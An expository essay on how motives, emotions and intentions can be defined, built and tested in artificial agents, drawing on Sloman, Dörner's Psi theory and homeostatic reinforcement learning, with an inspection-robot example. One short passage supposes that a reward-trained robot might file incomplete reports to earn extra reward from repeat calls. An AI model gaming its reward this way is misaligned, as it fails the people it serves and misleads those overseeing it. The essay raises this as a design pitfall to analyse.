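# Motives, emotions and intentions in artificial agents: how they differ and how to build and test for them

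## What motives, emotions and intentions do in an agent

An artificial agent is a computer system that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Delivery robots and computer-controlled game characters are examples. Engineers and psychologists often describe what happens inside an agent between sensing and acting with everyday words about people, such as motive, emotion and intention. A motive makes an agent tend towards some outcome. An emotion, on one influential account, changes how the agent perceives, thinks and acts. An intention is a motive that the agent has settled on and plans around.

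In people, motives, emotions and intentions tend to occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. Someone comes home hungry at half past four, finds no food, gets upset and decides to go to the shop at six. The hunger is a motive, the upset is an emotion and the decision produces an intention. Anyone building an agent has to build each of these separately or choose to leave one out.

Most of the groundwork is decades old. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs, unlike people, had no emotions and served one motive at a time. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, replied by sketching an information-processing system that would have both emotions and several motives. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions*, traced emotions to interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. In *The Emotions* (1986),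 the Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda put readiness to act at the centre of his account. A year later the philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that intentions are a distinct kind of state, not a mixture of desires and beliefs. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) grouped Simon's theory with Sloman and Croucher's because both treat emotions as disturbances that accompany interruptions and conflicts among goals. From the 1990s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed simulated agents with needs of their own, in which emotion is largely the way the agent's processing is running at the time.

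### Defining a state by what it does

A cognitive architecture is the lasting organisation of a mind, or of a program that does some of a mind's work. The agent's perceptions and goals change from minute to minute, while the architecture mostly stays the same. According to Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, a designer specifying an architecture has to say what kinds of component it has, how information and control signals flow between them, in what form each represents its information, and what each is for. In a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, a bump sensor that reverses the motors directly is a very different kind of component from a planner that compares several multi-step routes before the robot moves.

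An agent's architecture limits which states it can be in. A newborn baby, in Sloman's example, cannot be politically ambitious because it lacks the machinery, concepts and knowledge that such ambition requires. Architecture also limits simpler states, such as having a goal. Sloman notes that in very simple mechanisms a goal exists only implicitly, in how the parts are interacting at that moment, whereas more elaborate systems keep an explicit, lasting record of it. An agent that decides now to do something later needs some state that lasts until then.

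A person runs on nerve cells and a robot on silicon, but on the usual view they can be in the same kind of state because a state is identified by its causes and effects. This is the central idea of functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever the system's internal make-up. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory that defines pain without reference to nerve cells, as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. A functional state is an internal state identified by what causes it and what it does.

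Sloman thinks the apparent circularity of these definitions is harmless. The definition of pain mentions belief and desire, and a definition of desire will have to mention belief. Physicists also define force, mass and acceleration largely through their relations to one another, and they make all three more precise together as the theory improves. He expects concepts of mental states to become more precise in the same way, as theories of architecture get deeper.

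It also follows that calling a variable "fear" does not make it fear, since the variable may do nothing except change the colour of a light. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) excludes such cases. It requires an agent with "emotion-like control" to derive signals from its unmet needs and from its memory of similar past situations, and those signals must together bias which general policy the agent selects, such as approaching or fleeing. Other theorists would draw the line elsewhere, but the paper's eight requirements are of the right kind because someone could check them by inspecting the agent's internal workings.

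This kind of check cannot show whether the agent feels anything. A committed functionalist would say that any creature with a state that plays the role of pain is in pain. A designer needs only the much weaker claim that the state does its job, and doesn't have to settle whether functionalism is true. Simon, for example, counted feelings among the effects of an interrupting event and then largely ignored them. Borotschnig also says that his definition implies nothing about experience.

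### The states in the kitchen

The person in the kitchen believes that there is no food in the house. A belief is a state that represents how things are and that the agent relies on when it acts. It doesn't favour any action by itself. A hungry person with this belief goes to the shop, while someone who is about to move out does nothing about it.

Unlike a belief, a motive such as hunger marks an outcome as one to reach, keep or avoid, and tends to produce action to that end. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) use a broader term, "motivator", for whatever tends to "produce or modify or select between actions in the light of beliefs". The word "tends" matters in both definitions because a motive does not always lead to action. A hungry person in a job interview, for example, stays seated rather than leaving to eat. A motive also differs from the need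 behind it. A need is a standing requirement to keep something at a sufficient level, and it exists whether or not the agent is acting on it. A patient with a fever, for instance, may need food badly but have no appetite.

The upset starts when the person finds the fridge empty, which matters because it bears on a motive. Psychologists call the assessment of an event against one's motives and beliefs an appraisal, and this one is roughly "bad, and I didn't expect it". The person then starts to operate differently. Their attention keeps returning to the fridge, they easily recall other times a housemate ate everything, and they never think of borrowing pasta from next door. An emotion, as the term is used here, is an episode of this kind, in which events that matter to the agent's motives change its processing as a whole. Theorists disagree about which episodes qualify, and some would use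 the word only when there is bodily arousal or a loss of control.

A mood also changes processing, but it is not a response to a particular event. Someone who has been irritable since breakfast will take the empty fridge badly, and would have taken a late bus badly too. Sloman's examples suggest that emotions can last as long as moods. Grief and jealousy can persist for years, mostly dormant, and surface when there is a reminder or when nothing else is competing for attention. Unlike most moods, they are still about someone.

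The plan to shop at six is an intention. It persists while the person thinks about other things, guides further planning (find the bags, leave by quarter to), and rules out options that are incompatible with it. Hunger doesn't rule out other options in this way. A person can want dinner and also want to see the six o'clock film without inconsistency, but someone who has decided to shop at six has to turn the film down or change the plan.

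Motives, emotions and intentions can each occur without the other two. A guest waiting for the host to serve lunch is hungry but cheerful, and has nothing to decide. Someone opens the fridge after a large meal and is upset to find the cake she was saving gone, but she isn't hungry and has no thought of going out. Someone who shops every Thursday at six intends to go this Thursday too, though she is well fed and calm.

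These cases separate hunger, upset and a shopping plan, but they don't quite separate motives, emotions and intentions in general. The missing cake was upsetting because its owner had wanted it for the next day, and the Thursday trip serves a standing motive to keep the kitchen stocked. On the definitions above, an emotion needs a motive that events can bear on, and an intention is a motive that the agent has settled on. But an agent could have motives without emotions or intentions, and Simon described how it might manage. It could take its goals in turn, give each a fixed share of its time, or test every option against several criteria at once. He pointed out that none of this would need a special mechanism for emotion.

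### Why a designer keeps them apart

Sloman criticizes the everyday word "emotion" for mixing up motivations, attitudes, moods and other states. His main example is the popular claim that intelligence requires emotions. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim is trivially true, because an agent without preferences has no basis for choosing anything. If the word means states in which one part of a system disrupts the normal working of another, Sloman thinks the claim is false, because such states often interfere with sensible decisions.

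According to Sloman, his 1981 paper with Croucher argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that can interrupt or modulate other processes, and that these mechanisms make emotional states possible. Many readers took the paper to say that robots need emotions, but that doesn't follow. Similarly, a smoke alarm sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes go off over burnt toast, but the kitchen doesn't need the false alarms. The argument looks sound to me as far as it goes, though a designer could still decide that some emotion-like changes are worth having for their own sake.

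Emotions and intentions also solve different problems. In Simon's motive-only system, a new goal joins a queue and waits, which works unless something has to happen by a certain time. To handle such cases, Simon added a process that watches for urgent conditions more or less continuously and can interrupt the current activity. He identified emotion with the working of this interrupt system. Intentions deal with limits on how much an agent can do at once. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that a person cannot assess and plan for many motives simultaneously, or be in two places at once, and so has to decide which of several incompatible motives to adopt as intentions.

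Motives concern what matters to the agent, emotions concern how it should be processing things right now, and intentions concern what it has already settled and need not work out again. Different interventions change each of these. A sandwich removes the hunger, but the person may still be cross and may still go out at six, because there is no milk for the morning. An apology from the housemate can end the upset without relieving the hunger. News that the shop shuts at five ends the plan but not the hunger, and probably makes the upset worse. The states influence one another, so an intervention on one will often affect the others.

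### An inspection robot

A wheeled robot that inspects a large office building might have three motives: to map the building, to keep its battery charged, and to answer calls from staff who want it to look at a leak or a blocked vent.

Mapping is slow work that can nearly always wait and will one day be complete, whereas the robot will always need to recharge. The battery is a need in the strict sense: its level falls as the robot drives, and eventually the robot can no longer reach the charger. Beaudoin and Sloman use the term "terminal urgency" for how little time remains before it is too late to satisfy a motive at all. Simon remarked that hunger has to set in early enough to suit the animal's stores and the time it usually takes to find food. Likewise, the motive to recharge has to become active while the robot still has enough charge for the trip. Calls differ from both because they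 come from outside, at times the robot cannot predict, and a person is waiting.

It is safer to give the robot several motives that do not derive from a single top-level goal. If it charged only in order to map, it would have no reason to charge once the map was finished, and the next caller would have to wait for a robot with a flat battery. Beaudoin and Sloman describe people as having several such independent motives. The test world they proposed is similar to the robot's situation. It is a nursery with robot babies and robot nannies, whose batteries all run down, and a nursemaid with too little processing capacity to respond to every problem.

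Suppose the robot is on the third floor and has decided to finish the east corridor before it goes back to charge. Its battery is getting low when it finds a fire door shut across its usual route to the charger. The closed door affects the battery motive, and if the designer has provided for it, the robot's processing changes: it checks for open doors more often, plans only a move or two ahead and stops recording the finer details of the map. Someone on the ground floor then calls the robot, and it does not come.

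The robot may have failed to come because its motive to answer calls is too weak, because the change in processing narrowed its attention so much that it did not register the call, or because its intention to finish the corridor ruled out the detour. The person waiting by the leak would see the same behavior in each case, but the first problem requires a stronger motive, the second a milder change in processing, and the third different conditions for when the robot may drop a plan. Strengthening the motive to answer calls would do little for a robot that had not registered the call.

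## Giving an agent several motives and choosing between them

The inspection robot can have several motives, choose between them and act on the choice without anything that would count as an emotion. A low battery is a shortfall in one of the robot's needs, and it activates a motive to recharge. An attention filter either lets that motive interrupt the robot's planner or holds it back. If the motive gets through, a selection rule compares it with the motives to map the building and to answer calls, and the robot acts on the strongest. A designer has to specify all of these steps, and a mistake in any of them can leave the robot stranded with a flat battery.

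### From a need to a motive

Dörner's Psi theory covers the first steps in detail. *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), by Dörner, Schaub and Detje, describes a simulated steam engine that roams an island looking for water and for plants that contain oil. Each of its needs works like a tank with a target level, which activity drains and certain actions refill. A component called a motivator adds up signals about the shortfall, so its activity depends on both how large the shortfall is and how long it has lasted. The motivator's activity is the logarithm of this total, so it rises more slowly as the total grows. Without the logarithm, a need that had gone unmet for a day might outweigh all the others.

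Detecting a shortfall isn't enough for an agent to work out what to do about it. In Psi, thirst gives rise to a motive only when the motivator is linked to a goal, meaning a remembered situation in which the agent was able to drink. The agent learns these links from experience. If the engine once found oil next to a hazel bush, its memory of that place becomes linked to the energy motivator, and it will head there the next time it runs short. Places where falling rocks damaged it become situations to avoid. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016), which presents a later architecture based on Psi, describes a motive as an urge plus a goal situation. A robot could therefore register that its battery is at 20 per cent and still have no motive to drive to the charger, because it has never linked low charge with that place.

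Psi's needs include certainty and competence as well as supplies. The engine has a tank for certainty, which drains when something unexpected happens and fills when the engine's expectations come true. Dörner and colleagues point out that even an unpleasant event can confirm a prediction, as when someone foresees a thunderstorm and gets soaked. When certainty runs low, the engine explores. The tank for competence drains a little whenever any need stays unmet and fills whenever the engine satisfies one.

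The designer could model the robot's motive to map the building as a need for certainty, since the robot cannot predict what its movements will lead to in an unmapped corridor. The motive would then return after the map is complete, for instance when someone moves a partition wall, which it wouldn't do if the designer treated the map as a job with an end.

Theorists in this tradition disagree on how many needs there are. *PSI* (2013), an English-language account of the theory, uses five basic human needs, while Bach's diagram shows eight, one of them aesthetic. Neither number helps much in designing a robot, because the designer has to work out what the robot must maintain to keep running, and then what its owners want from it.

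### What a motive has to record

An agent may need to know more about a motive than its strength. Beaudoin and Sloman list several attributes. Suppose, for example, that a staff member calls the robot to look at a leak on the second floor.

| Attribute | What it records | The call about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The action, outcome or further consequence that the motive is about | The caller has a picture of where the water is coming from |
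| Importance | How much the content matters, for itself or as a means to something else | High, because the water is near an electrical cupboard |
| Urgency | How delay changes the costs, the benefits or the chance of success | Damage grows with every minute |
| Cost | The time, energy and other goals that the agent would have to give up | A lift ride and 4 per cent of the battery |
| Opportunity | Whether present circumstances make the goal cheaper than usual | Good, if the robot is already on the second floor |
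| Insistence | The motive's power to get attention, from a quick estimate | High, if the robot's software reacts to the word "water" |

Some of these attributes are hard to capture in a single entry. A goal that matters only as a means can matter very little even when the end is vital, if there are other ways to reach it. For example, getting to the charger on the third floor is not important if there is another one by the lift. Urgency also takes several forms. The battery has a deadline, while the leak gets steadily worse. In Beaudoin and Sloman's example of a third form, an unlocked bicycle is more likely to be stolen the longer it stands outside, but the loss happens all at once. Urgency can also fall and rise again, as it does for sowing seeds, so a designer who stores it as a countdown will misrepresent many motives.

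Beaudoin and Sloman also doubt that all of this can be put on one numerical scale. A committee member who will not tolerate unjustified discrimination can oppose a proposal as soon as he recognises that it discriminates, without attaching a number to the norm. They also don't think a person can measure a goal that serves health against one that serves friendship in common units. If people could, their preferences would be transitive, so anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C. Beaudoin and Sloman say that people's preferences are not transitive.

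This argument is about people, and a designer can still give a robot a single scale. Most of the selection rules below use one. But the designer must then decide how much battery charge a minute of a caller's time is worth, and the robot will apply that ratio in situations the designer never considered.

### Why the filter has to be quick

Suppose the robot's planner takes twenty seconds to assess a call fully, because it has to find a route, estimate the charge needed and work out which inspections would be late. Six calls in one minute would then require two minutes of planning. If the robot had to assess each call fully to decide whether it deserved an interruption, the assessment itself would interrupt the robot.

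Insistence avoids this problem because it is a rough estimate of importance and urgency that the agent can compute almost at once from available cues. For a call, these might be a few keywords and the floor it came from. The attention filter compares the estimate with a threshold and keeps motives that fall below it from reaching the planner. The threshold can vary, so the robot might raise it while crossing a crowded lobby and lower it in an empty stairwell.

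A quick estimate will sometimes be wrong. If someone reports a "damp patch" outside the server room and the software has no rule for "damp", the report never reaches the planner. If someone marks a squeaking door as urgent, the robot stops what it is doing. Lowering the threshold lets through more reports of both kinds, and raising it blocks more of both. Better cues would reduce both errors, but if they took as long to process as a full assessment, the filter would save no time.

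Beaudoin and Sloman separate insistence from the rules of thumb that an agent uses when it assesses a motive in a hurry. Those rules apply to a motive that the agent is already considering, whereas insistence affects whether it considers the motive in the first place. An insistent motive can even reach the planner and influence what the agent does without any assessment. A designer can limit the damage by making the robot check that the door matters before it drives off, and by having it go back through the blocked motives when it has nothing pressing to do. (If insistent motives keep getting through and the agent cannot hold them off, the result is what Sloman and Beaudoin call perturbance, which belongs with the emotions.)

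Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, designed a filter of this kind for a simulated warehouse agent. The agent generates its own goals, some in response to unexpected changes and others on a regular cycle, so nobody can predict how many it will have. Norman worries that an agent considering too many goals spends most of its effort on bookkeeping and searching. His mechanism attaches alarms to goals and uses a threshold to restrict planning to the few most pressing ones. Because goals can arise well before the time to act on them, the agent also has to store them without planning for them yet. The robot would need to do the same with a goal of inspecting a boiler every Monday.

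### Choosing a motive and staying with it

An agent considering several motives needs a rule for choosing one. Psi multiplies the strength of each need by the agent's current expectation of success, and the need with the largest product controls action. Dörner and colleagues argue that satisfying a strong need is worth more than satisfying a weak one, and that there is little sense in pursuing a goal that looks out of reach. In the simplest version, the strength of a need is proportional to its shortfall. They mention that the designer can also give some needs more weight than others, or add up the shortfall over time so that a small, lasting one outweighs a large, brief one.

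Bach's slides on MicroPsi list four factors that affect whether a motive becomes an intention: the relative strength of the urge, the opportunity, the expected probability of success, and a selection threshold that adapts to urgency. The threshold is the margin by which a rival motive must beat the current one before the agent switches. The slides don't combine these factors in a formula.

The following rule for the robot is only an illustration. It is Psi's rule with the optional weight written out:

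strength = weight × shortfall × chance of success

Let *b* be the battery level, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Charging has a weight of 1.0, a shortfall of 1 − *b* and a 0.9 chance of success, so its strength is 1.0 × (1 − *b*) × 0.9. Mapping has a weight of 0.8, a shortfall of 0.7 and a 0.95 chance of success, so its strength is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.532. The mapping shortfall would shrink as the map grew, but holding it fixed for now keeps the arithmetic simple.

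Charging becomes the stronger motive when 0.9 × (1 − *b*) exceeds 0.532, which happens when *b* drops below about 0.41. Without a selection threshold, the robot then heads for the charger, plugs in, and unplugs as soon as *b* climbs past 0.41, because mapping is now the stronger motive again. A few metres down the corridor, *b* falls below 0.41 and the robot turns back. This switching, which engineers call dithering, can go on all day without any mapping getting done.

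Adding a selection threshold of 0.1 means that the robot switches only when the other activity's strength exceeds the current one's by at least 0.1. While mapping, it switches to charging when the strength of charging reaches 0.632, which happens when *b* falls below about 0.30. While charging, it returns to mapping when the strength of charging drops to 0.432, when *b* is about 0.52. The table shows which activity the robot chooses at different battery levels.

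| Battery level | Strength of charging | No threshold | Threshold 0.1, already mapping | Threshold 0.1, already charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.360 | Map | Map | Map |
| 0.50 | 0.450 | Map | Map | Charge |
| 0.40 | 0.540 | Charge | Map | Charge |
| 0.30 | 0.630 | Charge | Map | Charge |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | Charge | Charge | Charge |

Between 0.30 and 0.52, the robot carries on with what it was doing. That band gives it about 22 per cent of the battery to use on each outing. If the trip to the charger and back uses 6 per cent, about 16 per cent is left for mapping.

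A larger threshold allows longer outings, but too large a threshold can leave the robot without enough charge to return. Suppose it needs 15 per cent of its charge to get back from the far end of the building. At *b* = 0.15, the strength of charging is 0.765, which is 0.233 above that of mapping, so any threshold larger than 0.233 can strand the robot. If the threshold is above 0.368, the robot never goes to charge, because even with an empty battery the strength of charging is only 0.9, which is 0.368 above that of mapping.

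The same margin also has to keep the robot on the charger for long enough. To keep it there until the battery is 90 per cent full, the margin would have to be at least 0.442, but with a margin that large the robot would never have gone to the charger. So no single margin gets this robot's battery to 90 per cent. The designer could use a different margin in each direction, give the robot an intention that commits it to finishing the charge, or use emotion to raise or lower the margin to suit the situation.

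Animals have other ways of dealing with conflicting motives. Jimenez-Rodriguez et al. describe time budgeting, in which biological rhythms divide time between activities, and switching, in which the current behaviour inhibits or releases its alternatives. Sometimes the conflict produces ambivalent behaviour, or behaviour unrelated to either motive. A time budget would suit the robot if it mapped by day and charged at night, but it would not help if the battery ran low at noon.

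### Motives that never get their turn

A selection rule can also starve a motive by never selecting it. This is harder to notice than dithering because the robot looks busy and sensible. Suppose a routine request to inspect a blocked vent has a strength of 0.45 and mapping has a strength of 0.532. The robot maps until its battery runs low, charges, and then maps again. It never inspects the vent, although some of the choices that put the vent off would be reasonable if they happened only once.

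One remedy is to let motives grow stronger while they wait, as Psi's motivators do. If the call gains 0.02 for every minute of waiting, it overtakes mapping by the required 0.1 in the tenth minute. The rate should depend on importance, because if every call ages at the same rate, twenty trivial ones will all be urgent by mid-morning. Ageing also doesn't help a motive that the attention filter has blocked unless its insistence rises too, because the selection rule compares only motives that pass the filter.

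Vital needs can also go unmet. Suppose the closed fire door lowers the estimated chance of reaching the charger from 0.9 to 0.5. The strength of charging is then at most 0.5, even with an empty battery, while mapping is still at 0.532, so the robot keeps mapping until its battery runs out. Multiplying by the chance of success makes sense when the agent can return to the neglected need later, but it can't do that with a flat battery. The problem gets worse if low charge also slows the robot, because the chance of success would then fall as the shortfall grew. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls this kind of feedback vulnerability: "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart".

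The designer could give charging a much larger weight. A safer choice might be a separate rule that makes the robot look for any route to any charger once *b* falls below 0.3, however strong its other motives are. The committee member's norm similarly takes effect without being weighed against anything.

The selection threshold can also keep the robot from completing a finite task. When only a tenth of the building remains to be mapped, the mapping shortfall is 0.1 and the strength of mapping is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.076. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot never leaves the charger to finish the map, because even at full charge, when the strength of charging is zero, mapping cannot beat it by 0.1. The mistake is that the threshold still protects charging after the robot has satisfied that motive. Dörner and colleagues define a motive as something that sustains action until the agent reaches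 the goal. If the threshold lapsed at that point, the robot could go back and finish the map.

### Rewards made out of needs

The designer has so far supplied the motives and the rule for choosing between them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. This is useful when nobody knows the best way to keep the battery charged in a busy building. But someone still has to decide what earns a reward. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) criticise standard models for treating this choice as largely arbitrary.

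One approach is to derive the reward from the agent's needs. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce their drives, which measure how far the body is from its desired state. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes earlier work in which Konidaris and Barto applied Hull's idea to reinforcement learning. They built a reward from several drives, with weights that changed over time to reflect which drive had priority.

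Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave the approach a general formula. They describe the agent's internal state at time *t* by a list of levels, one for each need, and give each level a set point, which is its ideal value. The drive *D* combines all the deviations from the set points:

$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_{i} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

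Here $H_t$ is the internal state, $h_{i,t}$ is the level of need *i* and $h_i^*$ is its set point. The numbers *m* and *n* control the shape of the function. The reward for whatever has just happened is the amount by which the drive fell:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

With *m* = *n* = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points. The 2014 paper mistakenly gives *m* = *n* = 1 for this case. Yoshida and colleagues give the correct values but swap *m* and *n* in the formula.

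Suppose the robot's battery is 0.3 below its set point and its map is 0.4 short of complete. With *m* = *n* = 2, the drive is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5. A full charge removes the battery's deviation and leaves a drive of 0.4, so the reward is 0.1. If the map were complete, the same charge would reduce the drive from 0.3 to zero, for a reward of 0.3. A pressing need therefore lowers the reward for satisfying a different one. Keramati and Gutkin regard this as a strength of the theory, because hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals and a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus. (The later review corrects a sign error in their inequality for this effect.) If *n* > *m* > 1, the formula also makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal and the agent averse to risk.

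Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its needs close to their set points, as long as it discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying a reward that is *t* steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. Over an unending run, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,[D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

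The starting drive $D(H_0)$ is fixed, so an agent can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. If $\gamma$ equals 1, the intermediate drives cancel over any finite stretch, leaving only the first and last. A robot that ran its battery almost flat every day would then receive as much total reward as one that stayed near its set point, provided both began and ended with the same charge.

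An agent trained this way can learn to act before a shortfall exists. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a cue before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over repeated trials, the simulated agents learned to start warming themselves at the cue, as the animals did. Likewise, if most calls came in at nine o'clock, the robot could learn to top up its battery at half past eight. A rule based only on current shortfalls would keep it mapping then, because its battery would still be fairly full.

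Safety during learning is less certain. In another simulation, the agent started 30 units from its set point and never went more than 40 units away over a million trials. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals might learn to avoid fatal states in this way, without visiting them. The result may not apply to robots, because each action in the simulation moved the agent by only one unit and the opposite action could undo it. A robot that takes the lift to the basement on 3 per cent charge may run out of power before it can return.

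The reward can also be wrong because the agent has to estimate how much an outcome will help. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals make this estimate from taste and smell, before digesting any food. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, and why saccharin is attractive although it contains no energy. If the robot counts contact with the dock as charging, it will learn to visit a corroded dock that supplies no current. The equivalence between reward and stability holds only when the estimates are right on average.

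### What a single reward hides

Suppose the robot with a battery shortfall of 0.3 and a map shortfall of 0.4 finishes the map, but uses so much charge that its battery ends up 0.5 below its set point. The drive was 0.5 before and is 0.5 now, so the total reward over the period, ignoring discounting, is zero. The robot would also have earned zero if it had stayed parked and neither level had changed. An engineer who saw only the reward could not tell that the robot had met one need at the expense of the other.

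The robot itself can keep this information. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, learning takes account of the separate internal levels as well as the outside world, so the robot can learn to behave differently with a flat battery than with an unfinished map. But the values it learns for its actions already include the trade-off between charging and mapping, so it has no separate step for choosing between the two motives. In Psi, an engineer can look up which motive is in control and by how much. To get similar information from a trained agent, the engineer has to record the level of each need alongside the reward, then change one level at a time to see which actions change.

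Having several needs also makes exploration harder. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an agent that has found water but not food, and must keep returning to the water while it searches elsewhere. It may have to let one need get worse for a while to satisfy another, which can look like a fault to someone watching only the worsening need.

Calls from staff fit this scheme less easily, because a leak on the second floor doesn't change the robot's internal state. *Homeostatic Coupling* applies the drive-reduction reward to a pair of agents, and in one condition each agent can observe its partner's internal state as well as its own. But observation alone would not make the robot help if its reward depended only on its own battery and map. The designer would have to add the caller's waiting time to the drive as another deviation and choose its weight relative to the others.

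### Motives that serve no reward

Sloman has argued that motives can have another source, which he calls architecture-based motivation. A mechanism in the agent produces a motive whenever it detects a certain kind of situation, and the agent acts on that motive without expecting or receiving any reward. Evolution could favour such mechanisms because the motives turn out to be useful, though the animal need not represent that usefulness or feel any benefit. For example, a young animal that explores and plays picks up knowledge that it cannot know it will need. Beaudoin and Sloman also include mechanisms that generate motives in their account of human motivation.

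This is easy to build into the robot. When a call arrives, a rule creates the goal of inspecting the relevant room. Reaching the room doesn't refill a reserve or increase any number the robot tracks.

The robot has no stored reward that an engineer could change to alter what it does. The engineer would have to change the rule. A defender of reward might reply that the robot behaves exactly as if it received one point for every call it answered, and that some such reward can be found for almost any orderly behaviour. That may be true as a description, but on the functional approach a state must have the right causes and effects inside the agent, and this robot has no reward state that does. Sloman's distinction therefore describes a real difference in how agents work, even when they behave alike.

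The two kinds of robot also fail differently. A robot that learned from a reward for each answered call might discover that an incomplete report brings a second call, and so a second reward. A robot with a fixed rule has nothing to gain from this, but it will never learn that one office on the fourth floor always calls about the same harmless noise, and it will go there every time until someone rewrites the rule.

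A designer can combine all of these sources. The battery could be a regulated need, calls could come from a rule, and the robot could learn its routes from reward. The selection step still has to compare the resulting motives, but a goal from a rule has no shortfall to put into the formula. The designer can make up a strength for it, as with the 0.45 for the blocked vent, or write an explicit priority, such as putting any leak near electrical equipment ahead of mapping whenever the battery has enough charge for the trip.

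## Deciding when a motivated state is an emotion

When a robot's battery runs low and it drives to the charger, it is acting on a motive, and few people would call it afraid. If every charger in the building is blocked and the robot can attend to nothing else, "afraid" seems a better description. A designer who wants the robot to work differently in an emotional state has to decide where between these two cases emotion begins. Theorists have proposed at least six criteria, which lead to different conclusions about the same robot.

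### Importance and failure

The simplest criterion counts a motivated state as an emotion when the motive is important enough. ACRES, a program that Frijda and Swagerman built in the 1980s, worked this way. In *Analysis of a model of emotions*, Moffat, Frijda and Phaf later examined what the program's emotions consisted of.

ACRES, an interface to a database, had a ranked list of concerns, Frijda's word for an agent's deep and lasting needs. From highest to lowest, they were staying alive, getting prompt input, getting accurate input, getting varied input, answering queries, and turning debugging messages on and off. When a user's behaviour affected one of the top four, the program printed a message in capitals, such as a complaint about slow typing. Users who ignored the complaints lost the right to change the database, and then the right to read it. In one session, a user typed the same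 command seven times in a row, with pauses, and asked the program to name its last emotion. It listed self-hatred at 89 per cent, anger at 88 and disgust at 79.

A cut-off on importance is easy to program, always gives a definite answer, and fits the fact that people seldom get emotional about trifles. Moffat and colleagues found ACRES's outbursts fairly plausible, and the messages even seemed to make users type faster. But when the researchers checked the source code, they found that answering queries counted as unemotional only because its importance fell below an arbitrary number. ACRES handled all its concerns in the same way, so lowering the number would have made answering queries emotional without changing how the program did it.

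Moffat and colleagues proposed a different criterion, based on whether the agent's usual response works. An animal that needs food gets hungry and looks for some. At this point it has only a motive. If it finds none, it may become angry, then frustrated, and finally despair. If someone offers it food just as it is giving up, it will feel enormous relief, though it may be no hungrier than when it set out. On their account, an agent first tries its habitual response, which takes little effort. An emotion arises only if that response fails or the agent expects it to fail, has little confidence in it, or sees that it has little control. The emotion then rouses the whole system to deal with the problem.

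The failure criterion explains how one need can lead to several emotions, which a cut-off on importance cannot do. It also requires machinery that ACRES lacked. The program kept almost no record of its recent goals, so it could not detect that a complaint had failed and printed it again. It could also praise a user for typing quickly and, at the same time, scold them for being dull. To meet the failure criterion, an agent has to remember what it was trying to do, predict what will happen next and estimate how long it has to think. Moffat and colleagues admit that estimating the time is hard, because often the only way to find out how long a procedure takes is to run it.

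One objection is that good news can also cause emotion. Someone who wins a raffle is delighted, though none of their routines has failed. Another is that ordinary software deals with failures all the time. Nobody thinks a satellite navigation system is upset when it works out another route around a closed road. Moffat and colleagues could reply that rerouting uses few resources, since they say easy problems don't produce emotion. But a chess program may use an hour of processor time on a hard position, and that doesn't look like emotion either. The criterion is only convincing if the failure also rouses the rest of the system, and a designer then has to specify what that involves.

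### Losing control of attention

A stricter test is whether the agent is in a state of perturbance. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) defines this as a state in which insistent motives, or alarm signals, distract or otherwise influence an agent's deliberation in a way that its reflective processes cannot easily suppress. Sloman and Croucher originally called this state "emotion". Beaudoin introduced the term "perturbance" in 1994 because researchers were spending so much effort arguing about what "emotion" should mean.

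To be in perturbance, an agent needs a layer that plans and weighs up motives, and a layer above it that decides what to think about and when. The upper layer may decide to put a motive off, but the motive keeps getting through the attention filter or using up some of the planning layer's capacity. An agent without the upper layer can't lose control of its attention in this sense, because it has no such control.

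Perturbance is also a disposition, meaning that the motive would keep coming back if the agent tried to put it aside, even if the agent is not trying now. An engineer could test for this by instructing the robot to put charging aside for ten minutes and counting how often the motive returns to the planner. If it does not return, the robot was only giving its full attention to something important.

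An agent can develop perturbance without anyone building it in. Sloman and Croucher compared it to thrashing, in which a computer with too many tasks and too little memory spends most of its time swapping data in and out. Thrashing can happen in any system that handles several tasks with limited resources, even though no engineer adds it on purpose. For the same reason, Beaudoin and colleagues say that perturbance has no function of its own, although the mechanisms that make it possible do.

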